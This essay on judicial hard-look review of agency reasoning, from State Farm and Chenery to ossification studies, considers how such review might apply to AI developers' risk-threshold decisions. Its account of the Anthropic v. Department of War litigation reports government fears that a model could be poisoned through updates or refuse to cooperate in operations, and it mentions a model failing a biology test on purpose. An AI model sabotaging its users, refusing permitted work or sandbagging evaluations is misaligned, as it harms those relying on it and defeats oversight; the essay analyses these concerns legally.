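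In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court deferred to the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads. The Board had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Its environmental report ran to more than 3,600 pages, but the appeals court in Washington wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such a report, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

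The rulings are compatible if the EPA left a question about its central calculation unanswered, while the Board made a defensible choice about where to stop its analysis. The statutes also differed. The environmental law in *Seven County* required the Board to prepare a report but did not dictate what it should decide afterwards. A skeptic could argue that the rulings favored industry, which won both times, and two cases cannot rule that out.

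### Can an agency be rational with few reasons?

In *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), Harvard law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts should demand less justification from agencies. They point out that agencies have limited information, and that gathering more uses up their limited time and money. At some point an agency has no further reason to prefer one option over another, but it still has to choose. Suppose the evidence supports a pollution limit anywhere between 5 and 10 units, and a better study would take ten years. An agency that picks 7 cannot show that 7 is better than 8, but it can still have a good reason for picking some number now. Gersen and Vermeule think courts should accept that kind of reason.

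They also argue that the Supreme Court already reviews agencies this way. By their count, agencies had won about 92% of the arbitrariness challenges the Court had decided since *State Farm*. They think *Baltimore Gas* is a better guide to the Court's practice than *State Farm*, which law students learn as the leading case.

The count covers only cases the justices chose to hear, and the government's lawyers select which defeats to appeal. It is therefore a poor guide to outcomes in the lower courts, where most challenges end. It also predates several prominent losses, including *Ohio* and a 2019 decision rejecting the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

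An agency can usually explain easily why it stopped its research early. If it went ahead because the next study would take ten years, it can say so in a sentence. If it doesn't, a court cannot tell whether officials weighed the disadvantages of waiting or never thought about them. Gersen and Vermeule therefore have a better argument against courts that demand more research than against courts that demand an explanation. The distinction would matter for an AI developer, which might stop testing because further tests would reveal little or because a rival was about to release a product.

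### A risk finding about an AI company

On August 27, 2026, in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a federal judge in San Francisco applied the *State Farm* test to a government finding that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a risk to national security. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The court had to decide how much to trust officials who claim expertise about AI, though the case concerned a government's judgment of a developer, not a developer's judgment of its own model.

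The dispute began over a contract. The Defense Department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and on March 3 he formally did so. The statute he used defines such a risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

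Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and its main claims did not hold up well.

| Michael's claim | Lin's findings |
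|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. | Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after deployment on the department's systems. |
| Claude could "drift" or contain hidden biases. | A deployed model does not change on its own. The department and its cloud providers test each new model, and officials did not explain why testing would miss these problems. |
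| Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. | Nothing showed that it sought more than its usage restrictions. Michael later traced the claim to a discussion of how the department could request exceptions. |
| Anthropic's leadership questioned a military use of Claude. | An unnamed executive made a comment to a contractor. The company took no action, and its chief executive told the department that it had no objection. |

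The department's conduct also contradicted the memorandum. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Lin found no record of a supply chain concern before the February announcement. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract.

The government argued that predicting supply chain risk was within its special expertise and that review must therefore be "most deferential", a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*. By then it no longer relied on Anthropic having access to deployed models, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version and that the department could not trust a supplier that had been so hostile in public. Lin answered that many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them in having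 asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. Even with maximum deference, she found no articulable basis for suspecting it of covert sabotage.

The statute allowed a designation only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Hegseth declared that they were not, but Lin found no discussion of any such measure in the record, although the department could have used its ordinary powers to stop buying from Anthropic. She concluded that the government's reasons were implausible and contrary to the evidence, and that it had apparently failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.

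Lin also found that the stated reasons looked like a pretext for punishing a critic, and that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. These findings make her ruling a poor guide to how a court would treat an honest but badly explained judgment.

### The opposite result on the same record

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the company challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 the court upheld it by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the two courts considered the same facts and record, but the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the first refers to an adversary. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent.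 Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required it under both laws.

The majority asked whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. According to Steptoe, the majority cited two incidents. Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with their questions, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority accepted the department's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations, leading to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had given up its claim about deployed models here too, but the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also gave weight to past refusals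 that Anthropic had since resolved.

The different definitions explain much of the conflict between the rulings, but probably not all of it. Mondaq reports that the appeals court accepted that the department had shown that less restrictive measures were unavailable, and treated the failure to follow required procedures as harmless. Lin had ruled against the government on similar points under the other statute. The appeals judges had shown caution in April, when they refused to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

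Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government signaled in August that it would appeal Lin's decision, as The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported, but after the September ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* noted no further action in the California case. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

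### What makes an uncertain judgment survive

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Michael both made predictions that nobody could check in advance. The Commission explained how its prediction could fail and why it thought failure unlikely, while Michael described what a hostile supplier might do without showing that Anthropic had the means or a reason to do it. A court can defer to an expert's judgment of the evidence only if the expert considered evidence. The case for deference is also stronger when the right expert made the assessment. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael ran research and engineering.

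The outcome of review also depends heavily on what the decision-maker has to find. Hegseth's designation failed where the law required a risk of sabotage by an adversary, and survived where a risk from "any person" was enough. Safety frameworks also differ in the finding they require. OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule the capability out, and a developer can support that finding with little evidence. A finding that a model is safely below the threshold would be much harder to defend, because the developer would have to explain why the remaining uncertainty did not matter.

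If a legislature adopted this kind of review for decisions about whether a model crosses a risk threshold, a developer could follow the Commission's example by disclosing which tests might understate the model's abilities, explaining why it thinks the error is small, and identifying which of its assumptions were cautious. It would have some freedom to decide how many misuse scenarios to study, as the railroad regulator did in *Seven County*. But if one of its own testers had objected in writing that a key biology test was too easy to fail on purpose, *Ohio* suggests that the developer could not answer by citing its "holistic judgment".

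## Why must the reasons be those given at the time?

In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court refused to consider objections to an airbags-only rule that lawyers raised after the agency had acted. It was applying the contemporaneous-reasons rule, under which a court judges an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time of the decision. The rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company that reached the Court twice. The agency in that dispute lost the first time, gave new reasons for the same result, and won the second time.

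### The two Chenery decisions

Federal Water Service Corporation owned water, gas and electric companies in thirteen states. Under a 1935 law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to approve any plan to reorganize a company of this kind. Federal's managers submitted four plans between 1937 and 1940. During that period the managers, including C. T. Chenery, bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares for about $328,000. The fourth plan would have converted preferred shares into stock in a new company, and the managers' portion of that stock would have had a book value of about $1.16 million.

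The SEC accepted that the managers had bought their shares openly and at a fair price. It still refused to let them convert the shares as the other holders could, and made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. The managers were fiduciaries, meaning they had to act in the shareholders' interests, and the SEC believed the courts already prohibited fiduciaries from trading in this way.

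In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the courts had not prohibited managers from trading during a company's reorganization. The SEC's lawyers offered a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that the agency knew from long experience how dangerous it was to let them trade during one. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that Congress had given the SEC power to act on such grounds. But the SEC had not relied on them when it issued its order, so the Court sent the case back by four votes to three.

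Frankfurter had to explain why courts should treat agencies differently from lower courts. An appeals court will uphold a correct judgment even if the trial judge gave the wrong reason, because it can supply the right legal reason itself. It cannot do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find and no jury has found. Frankfurter thought a court likewise could not supply an agency's policy judgment, because Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to decide what was fair to investors.

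Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough. He complained that the Court could make the agency "use more words" but that the words would add nothing. He was right about the result, since the SEC reconsidered and in 1945 again refused to let the managers convert their shares. But this time it explained that managers could use their control over accounts, dividends and the plan itself to push down the share price while they were buying. It also explained that it would not look for bad intent in each case because nobody could realistically prove that a manager's private interest had had no effect.

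The Supreme Court upheld the new order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote that the earlier ruling had decided only that the first order could not stand on the reasons the SEC had supplied. The agency then had to "deal with the problem afresh", and its mistake did not entitle the managers to a decision in their favor.

Justice Robert Jackson, who had joined the 1943 majority, thought the second ruling made judicial review a "hopeless formality". He noted that the order, the evidence and the statute had not changed. He also mocked the Court for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that the Court itself said the agency had never faced. His most serious objection was that no law or regulation had forbidden the purchases when the managers made them. But that objection is about retroactive punishment, and it would have been just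 as strong if the SEC had given its better reasons in 1941.

The SEC also had a real choice in 1943, even though it reached the same result again. It could have let these managers convert their shares and banned the practice for the future. In a letter to Chief Justice Harlan Stone nine days before the first decision, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that a general rule would have created "a totally different situation". He preferred to hint at this in the opinion, because the SEC might read a plain statement as an invitation to issue such a rule. If the Court had upheld the first order on the lawyers' argument, it would have made that choice for the agency.

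### Explaining an old decision or making a new one

When a court finds an agency's reasons inadequate, the agency has two options, and the difference between them decided *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 program that protected about 700,000 people from deportation and let them apply for work permits. They had all come to the United States as children and had either entered without legal status or later lost it.

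In September 2017 the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that DACA was unlawful. The next day Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, ended the program in a memorandum that gave this as her only reason. Several groups sued. A federal judge in Washington found that she had not adequately explained the decision, but he delayed his order for 90 days so that DHS could improve its explanation. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memorandum. She repeated that DACA was illegal and added that DHS should avoid the program even if its legality was only doubtful. She also gave policy reasons, such as a preference for deciding cases individually and a wish to show that the government would enforce immigration law.

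The Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that DHS could have explained Duke's original reasoning more fully, or made a new decision with new reasons, provided it followed the procedures for a new decision. Nielsen took the first option when she said that she "declined to disturb" Duke's decision, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. Her doubts about legality were a different reason from illegality, because an agency may choose to live with a legal risk but presumably has to stop doing something unlawful. Her policy reasons were also new, since Duke had not mentioned policy.

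The Court therefore reviewed only Duke's memorandum, which had a gap much like the one in *State Farm*. The Attorney General had relied on a court ruling about work permits and other benefits. That court had not questioned the government's power to defer deportation, which was the main purpose of DACA, and Duke never explained why she was ending that protection too. She had also ignored the people who had started degrees, careers and families while relying on the program. Nielsen's memorandum did discuss their reliance, but the Court refused to consider that discussion.

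Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule against post hoc rationalization exists to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court, whereas Nielsen was the official in charge. He found it odd to exclude her explanation and then send the case back so that DHS could explain itself. Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Officials, like lawyers, can adjust their reasons to suit a lawsuit, and Nielsen wrote hers nine months after the decision, when three courts had already pointed out its flaws.

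Kavanaugh had the better account of many earlier cases, which did involve lawyers' arguments. But DHS could easily have avoided the problem by having Nielsen issue her own decision to end DACA. That decision would have differed in substance from Duke's, because Duke had presented ending the program as something the law required, while Nielsen would have been choosing to end it and would have had to answer for that choice.

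### The record rule

The contemporaneous-reasons rule limits which justifications a court will consider, and a related rule, the record rule, limits which evidence it will consider. The record rule comes from the APA's instruction to review "the whole record", which the Supreme Court applied in a case about a highway.

In 1969 Secretary of Transportation John Volpe approved a plan to run a six-lane interstate through Overton Park in Memphis. The road would have destroyed 26 acres of the 342-acre park and cut off its zoo from the rest. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but Volpe did not say why he thought there was none. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced sworn statements written for the lawsuit, which said that Volpe had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. The lower courts relied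 on these statements.

In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Thurgood Marshall ruled that affidavits prepared for the litigation were not enough, because they were post hoc rationalizations and not the record. The trial court had to review the material that was before Transportation Secretary Volpe when he approved a highway route through the park. Since Volpe had given no reasons at the time, the judge could also ask for an explanation and question the officials involved, but had to treat a late explanation critically. After further proceedings Volpe reconsidered, and in 1973 he declined to approve the route. The highway was never built through the park.

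In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to a decision with a very short explanation. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused to allow a new bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. He wrote that he could not find a need for it and listed five institutions that already served the area. An appeals court thought this too vague to review and ordered a trial at which both sides could present new evidence. The justices reversed, holding that the trial court should look at "the administrative record already in existence" and could ask the Comptroller for more explanation. But he had given a reason, and the court had to judge his decision by whether the record supported that reason.

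The record rule restricts challengers as much as agencies. The bank's founders could not win by showing a judge evidence of demand that they had never shown the Comptroller. A court does not ordinarily fault a prediction because later events proved it wrong, and an agency cannot defend a careless prediction with a study it ran afterwards.

### Internal deliberations

The "whole record" that courts review usually excludes documents in which staff argue about what the agency should do, such as drafts and frank recommendations, although the agency generally has to include the facts and studies it considered. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that deliberative documents written before a decision are not part of the record, so an agency need not list the ones it leaves out.

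Courts are just as reluctant to let officials be questioned about their thinking. In 1941 the Supreme Court said that a trial judge should not have let lawyers examine the Secretary of Agriculture on how he had decided a matter of stockyard fees. It compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about a judgment. The appeals court in *Bank of Commerce of Laredo v. City National Bank of Laredo* (1973) relied on that ruling and on *Camp* when it refused to let a bank question the Comptroller.

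The usual defense of these limits is that staff will stop writing down their doubts if an opponent can later quote them in court. The limits also suit a system in which a court reviews the reasons an agency officially adopted, because one employee's view is not the agency's. But the limits make it harder to tell when an agency has ignored its own experts. A staff memorandum warning that a key study was unreliable would be good evidence that the agency had overlooked an important problem, but if the memorandum counts as deliberation, the challenger may never learn that it exists.

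*Overton Park* gave agencies some reason to explain their decisions when they make them. If an agency made findings at the time, a court will not question its officials unless challengers make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", but if it made none, the court may question them without that showing.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

Challengers rarely succeed in making that showing. According to the National Law Review's *Going Beyond*, every federal appeals circuit recognizes the exception, but the overwhelming majority of courts have declined to use it. The best-known successful challenge concerned the 2020 census.

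In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. A few months later he added a memorandum to the record, admitting that he had begun considering the question before the request and had asked the Justice Department whether it would make one. *State Of New York v. United States Department of Commerce* (2018) recounts that on July 3 Judge Jesse Furman, who was hearing a challenge to the question, found a strong showing of pretext or bad faith and allowed the challengers to seek evidence beyond the record. He also ordered Ross to testify, but the Supreme Court blocked that order.

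The justices thought Furman had acted too soon. But the government had since agreed to add more than 12,000 pages to the record, and Gavoor and Platt (2020) note that the Court treated them as properly included. Those pages showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start of his tenure, that his staff had looked for an agency that would ask for it, and that the Voting Rights Act had come up late in the process.

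In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, Roberts (2019) found that the evidence before Ross could support a decision to ask about citizenship. He accepted that officials may have unstated or political motives alongside their stated ones. But he and four other justices concluded that the only reason Ross had given was contrived, and that reviewing invented reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed, writing that judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

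The exception follows from *Chenery*. The contemporaneous-reasons rule prevents an agency from changing its reasons after the decision, but an official can satisfy it by preparing a false reason beforehand. The exception, however, depends on documents that the agency controls and that courts usually exclude. If Ross's department had produced only its first, shorter record, the Court might have accepted his explanation.

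### When the error made no difference

Section 706 of the APA also says that courts must take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", usually called harmless error, which means that courts should not set aside a decision because of a mistake that hurt nobody. Congress enacted this rule in 1946, three years after the first *Chenery* decision. The rule is hard to reconcile with *Chenery* because a court that upholds a flawed decision on the ground that the agency would have reached the same result anyway comes close to making the decision in the agency's place.

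In *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023), the Supreme Court suggested that a court must send a case back to the agency unless the law required the agency to reach the same result. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, recalled in the Yale Journal on Regulation that he had called the decision "unnecessary, unfortunate, and unpersuasive". He had argued earlier that courts set aside too many agency decisions over harmless errors.

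The Supreme Court retreated from *Calcutt* in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the e-cigarette case. The FDA said its failure to read the applicants' marketing plans was harmless because the plans would not have changed its decision. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025), the agency based this claim on having read materially indistinguishable plans from other manufacturers and rejected those applications too. The foundation is an advocacy group that had supported the e-cigarette makers.

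The appeals court had rejected the FDA's argument under *Calcutt*, and the Supreme Court told the appeals court to apply a less rigid test. The Regulatory Review reports that sending a case back to the agency may be unnecessary when, for example, the error did not affect the agency's procedure or the substance of its decision. But an agency does not automatically win by showing that it would have reached the same result. The Court declined to say fully how the two rules fit together.

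The FDA's argument is stronger than the usual claim that an agency would have done the same thing. A court can look at the agency's actual decisions on nearly identical plans, so it has less need to guess. An agency that ignored a unique piece of evidence could not point to such decisions. Harmless error also does not let an agency replace a bad reason with a good one, so the FDA still had to defend its stated reason for refusing the products, the lack of rigorous scientific evidence.

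### Is the rule worth the delay?

In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007), the law professor Kevin Stack argues that the contemporaneous-reasons rule follows from the constitutional limits on Congress's power to delegate. Congress may give an agency broad discretion only if the agency itself exercises that discretion within the limits of the statute, and a court can check this only if the agency states its grounds. On this argument, lawyers cannot supply missing grounds later, because Congress gave the power to the SEC's commissioners and not to the attorneys who represent them.

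Stack's argument fits Frankfurter's opinion well, but it may imply too much. If the Constitution requires the rule, Congress could not freely weaken it with a harmless-error clause, yet the justices in *White Lion* treated the conflict as one between their precedents and a statute. The argument also does not directly apply to a private AI developer, which does not get its power to release a model from Congress.

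Roberts gave more practical reasons in *Regents*. The public can respond to a decision only if it knows the real grounds, and neither courts nor challengers should have to deal with reasons that keep changing. The rule also encourages honest deliberation. An official who knows that later arguments won't count has to work out the reasons before acting, when discovering a weak argument can still change the decision. Afterward, the official mostly has an incentive to defend it.

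The rule can also encourage an agency to write defensively, listing every reason it can think of in the hope that one will survive review. Nielsen called her reasons "separate and independently sufficient", the kind of wording someone preparing for a lawsuit would use. The pretext exception discourages invented reasons, but it does little to discourage sincere reasons that played no real part in the decision.

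Delay is the more serious problem. The SEC needed almost six years and two trips to the Supreme Court to enforce a result it had announced in 1941. Kavanaugh predicted that the only practical consequence of *Regents* would be "some delay", because DHS could repeat Nielsen's reasons in a new memorandum. DHS never completed a new termination of DACA before the administration left office in January 2021. Alito had complained that judges were blocking the policy for an entire presidential term without ever finding it unlawful. The census ruling left Ross free to try again, but SCOTUSblog reported that the government had said it needed to finalize the form by the end of the same month. The administration soon gave up on the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

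These cases weaken the claim that the rule only postpones the same outcome. The SEC made the same decision again, but Volpe changed his mind, and the citizenship question never went on the 2020 census. Two courts ordered DHS to let existing DACA recipients renew, but Duke's decision still kept out new applicants while the lawsuits went on. The cases also make Alito's complaint harder to dismiss, because a deadline can turn a ruling about reasons into a ruling about policy. Courts can reduce the damage by leaving a decision in force while the agency explains it. That works best when a few more months under the decision would do little harm, and it would have been a poor solution for a census form that the government could print only once.

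## Does this kind of review improve decisions?

Hard-look review could improve decisions in two ways. A court may catch a mistake and make the agency reconsider, and an agency that expects a court to examine its reasons may decide more carefully. Researchers have studied how often agencies change course after losing in court, how judges vote, how much review slows agencies down, and how people reason when they expect to have to justify their decisions. These studies don't directly measure whether reviewed decisions turn out better.

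### What agencies do after losing in court

Schuck and Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) found that agencies made major changes after 40% of remands in cases from the 1980s, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the Notice & Comment blog about the federal appeals court in Washington. The paper questioned lawyers' usual assumption that a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. The columnist had expected a figure lower than 40%, and found no recent figures in a brief search.

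The column also described a case that the Postal Regulatory Commission lost over how it sets prices for postal services that face competition, such as package delivery. On remand, the Commission adopted the same formula again with a revised analysis, and the court upheld it.

The 40% figure does not mean that review improved 40% of the decisions. An agency may change its decision because a new administration took office or because the facts changed during the lawsuit. An unchanged decision may have been sound before the review. In *Chenery*, the SEC reached the same result twice but explained it much better the second time. The figure also covers only cases the agency lost, so it does not measure how the threat of review affects decisions that nobody challenges.

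Christopher Walker and Jim Saywell have tried to study more than whether agencies change their results. Walker introduced their article on remands in the Yale Journal on Regulation by asking whether agencies listen to courts and respond to them. Even an agency that listens may take a long time to respond. In the *Committee Meeting Minutes* (2013) of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on agency procedure, a lawyer who litigated against the FCC described waits of three to five years for an agency to act on a remand. One lawyer's estimate is weak evidence of the average wait, but an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in three years.

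### Do judges apply the test evenly?

A court might send back a decision because the explanation is poor or because the judges dislike the policy. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) examined whether judges' policy views affect arbitrariness review, and *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) summarized the evidence. Judges appointed by Republican presidents were significantly more likely to strike down liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and Democratic appointees did the opposite. In the federal appeals courts, where three judges usually hear a case, the pattern was strongest when presidents of one party had appointed all three.

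Miles and Sunstein had "grave doubts" that hard-look review was working as a neutral safeguard against agencies' errors and biases, and they suggested that courts might need to soften it. They did not conclude that politics dominated judges' votes.

This kind of study can show that judges disagree along party lines, but not which judges are right. If one administration's agencies had explained their decisions badly, appointees of both parties should have ruled against them more often. A gap between the two groups on similar cases therefore suggests that the cause is the judges rather than the agencies' explanations. One group could be too harsh, the other could be too lenient, or both could be true. Researchers also have to label each agency decision liberal or conservative, which is sometimes hard.

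*Judges, Ideology, and Policy in the Administrative State* (Jordan 2001) examined cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the appeals court in Washington sent back EPA rules under the hard-look doctrine. Jordan reported that his results contrasted sharply with studies that had found a significant degree of partisan voting on that court. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who studies only the rules that judges sent back can ask whether the judges' criticisms were fair, but cannot see the weak explanations that sympathetic judges let through.

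*Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter?* also describes a remedy proposed by Miles and Sunstein, which is to include appointees of both parties on every three-judge panel. The two judges from one party could still outvote the third, but hearing a different view might moderate them. A legislature that created a reviewer for threshold calls could borrow this idea and appoint people who disagree about AI risk. It would need some other way to find out their views, because it couldn't use the appointing president as a rough guide, as one can with judges.

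It is also unclear how much the formal standard of review affects who wins. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of litigation since 1875, raises the possibility that the law of deference makes no difference to agencies' success in court. But win rates are hard to interpret because both sides adapt. If judges became stricter, agencies might write better explanations, settle their weakest cases, and win as often as before.

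### Does review slow agencies down?

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that Congress, the White House and especially the courts had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies could no longer do enough of it. This is the classic statement of what scholars call the ossification thesis. According to Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), McGarity thought an agency needed a "Herculean effort" to assemble a record and write an explanation that would survive hard-look review. The agency might therefore regulate too slowly, abandon proposals, never make them, or look for ways around the normal procedure.

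NHTSA, the agency that lost *State Farm*, is one of the main examples. According to a study by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst that the Yackees cite, the agency lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall. It largely stopped writing new safety standards and turned to recalls. The shift may have been a sensible way to avoid losing in court, but a recall fixes a defect only after people are driving the car. A study of remands would not capture this effect.

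Jason and Susan Yackee wanted to know whether such cases were typical. They collected 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. The department manages public land and protects endangered species, among other tasks. They compared the period up to 1975 with the later years, when rulemaking should have become harder if McGarity was right.

| Measure | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
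|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules finished within a year of the proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Rules took longer in the later period, but only 17 in the whole study took five years or more. Excluding the first five years, when the department rarely used the normal procedure, its yearly output rose by more than 50%. The Yackees also looked for signs that the department was avoiding public comment, for instance by issuing more rules without it, and found no obvious increase in avoidance. They concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and relatively weak.

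A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the courts. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rulemaking by more than 170%, largely because Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. The Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 36% fewer final rules, perhaps because Congress had lost interest in its work. The White House also began reviewing agencies' rules more closely during these years. The Yackees acknowledged that they could not count rules that agencies never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

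The word counts are relevant to the claim that review makes agencies write defensively. In a 1959 rule, the Park Service said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without naming them. For a 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington, it wrote nearly 6,000 words in response to comments and about 6,000 more on the rule's history and purpose. The Yackees think that longer explanations probably help the public comment and hold officials to account. That seems right for the 1959 rule, since its explanation told the public almost nothing. But readers cannot tell from a word count whether an explanation is useful or is padding that lawyers added in case of a lawsuit.

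Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had tested the wrong claim. He said scholars never thought every rule was ossified, although he admitted they often wrote as if they did. He argued that ossification affects controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred or so a year that the White House calls economically significant, and that any average including thousands of routine rules would hide it. Pierce now wants to keep *State Farm*, but in 2012 he recalled being "surprised and dismayed" by it.

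Pierce also argued that the Yackees started measuring too late, because agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal. He cited a study of 90 EPA rulemakings by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, who found that the work before the proposal took about four years on average, and the work after it about a year and a half. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. This is doubtful because Wagner's team studied limits on toxic air pollutants, which probably need far more preparation than a typical rule about a national park.

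Other studies mostly support the Yackees, but they don't answer Pierce's main objection. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up at first, though the effect might fade or reverse as a proposal aged. Jordan (2000) examined 71 cases in which rules faced remand and concluded that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies" in pursuing their goals, as quoted by Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that those agencies still issue numerous rules, though such surveys depend on officials' accounts of their own work.

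The Yackees have good evidence that the typical rule is not ossified. Pierce may still be right that the most important rules are, but he relied mainly on case studies, and he called the lack of systematic research on such rules "a major gap in our knowledge". Threshold calls resemble those rules more than the average one, because they are technical, the stakes are high, and somebody with money will usually object. The Yackees' averages are therefore weak evidence that review wouldn't ossify threshold calls.

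### How people reason when they must justify themselves

Unlike researchers studying courts, psychologists can randomly assign people to explain their judgments. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments of this kind in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that having to justify a decision improves thinking only under particular conditions. It works best when people learn of the requirement before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

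Under other conditions, accountability can lead people to justify their decisions better without making better ones. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move toward that view. Those who have already committed to a decision look for arguments that they were right, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Accountability can even make some errors worse. For example, someone who has to justify a prediction may try to use every available fact, including irrelevant ones.

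Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished accountability for results, such as whether a manager's investment made money, from accountability for process, such as how she chose it. In the experiments, people who had to answer for results were more likely to keep putting money into a failing project, apparently to prove themselves right. People who had to answer for their process tended to weigh the alternatives more evenly.

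Hard-look review mainly holds an agency accountable for its process, and it meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The agency knows in advance that it may have to defend its reasoning, but it usually doesn't know which judges will hear the case. The contemporaneous-reasons rule also makes it pointless to invent better arguments after the decision.

However, Wagner and her colleagues, whom Pierce quotes, concluded that a rule must be "essentially in final form at the proposed rule stage" to survive in court. Public comments therefore reach an agency that has already committed itself, which is when people in the experiments became defensive. A developer could have the same problem if its staff wrote the safety case after executives had announced a launch date. If a legislature wanted this kind of review for judgments about whether a model crosses a threshold, it could require developers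 to state before testing which results would count as crossing it. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are a step in this direction.

The experiments also have limits. The participants were often students, who worked alone on short tasks with little at stake. In an agency or a company, the person who makes a decision may not write the explanation. If lawyers write it, they could do all the extra thinking while the officials or engineers judge the evidence as before.

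### Better reasons and better results

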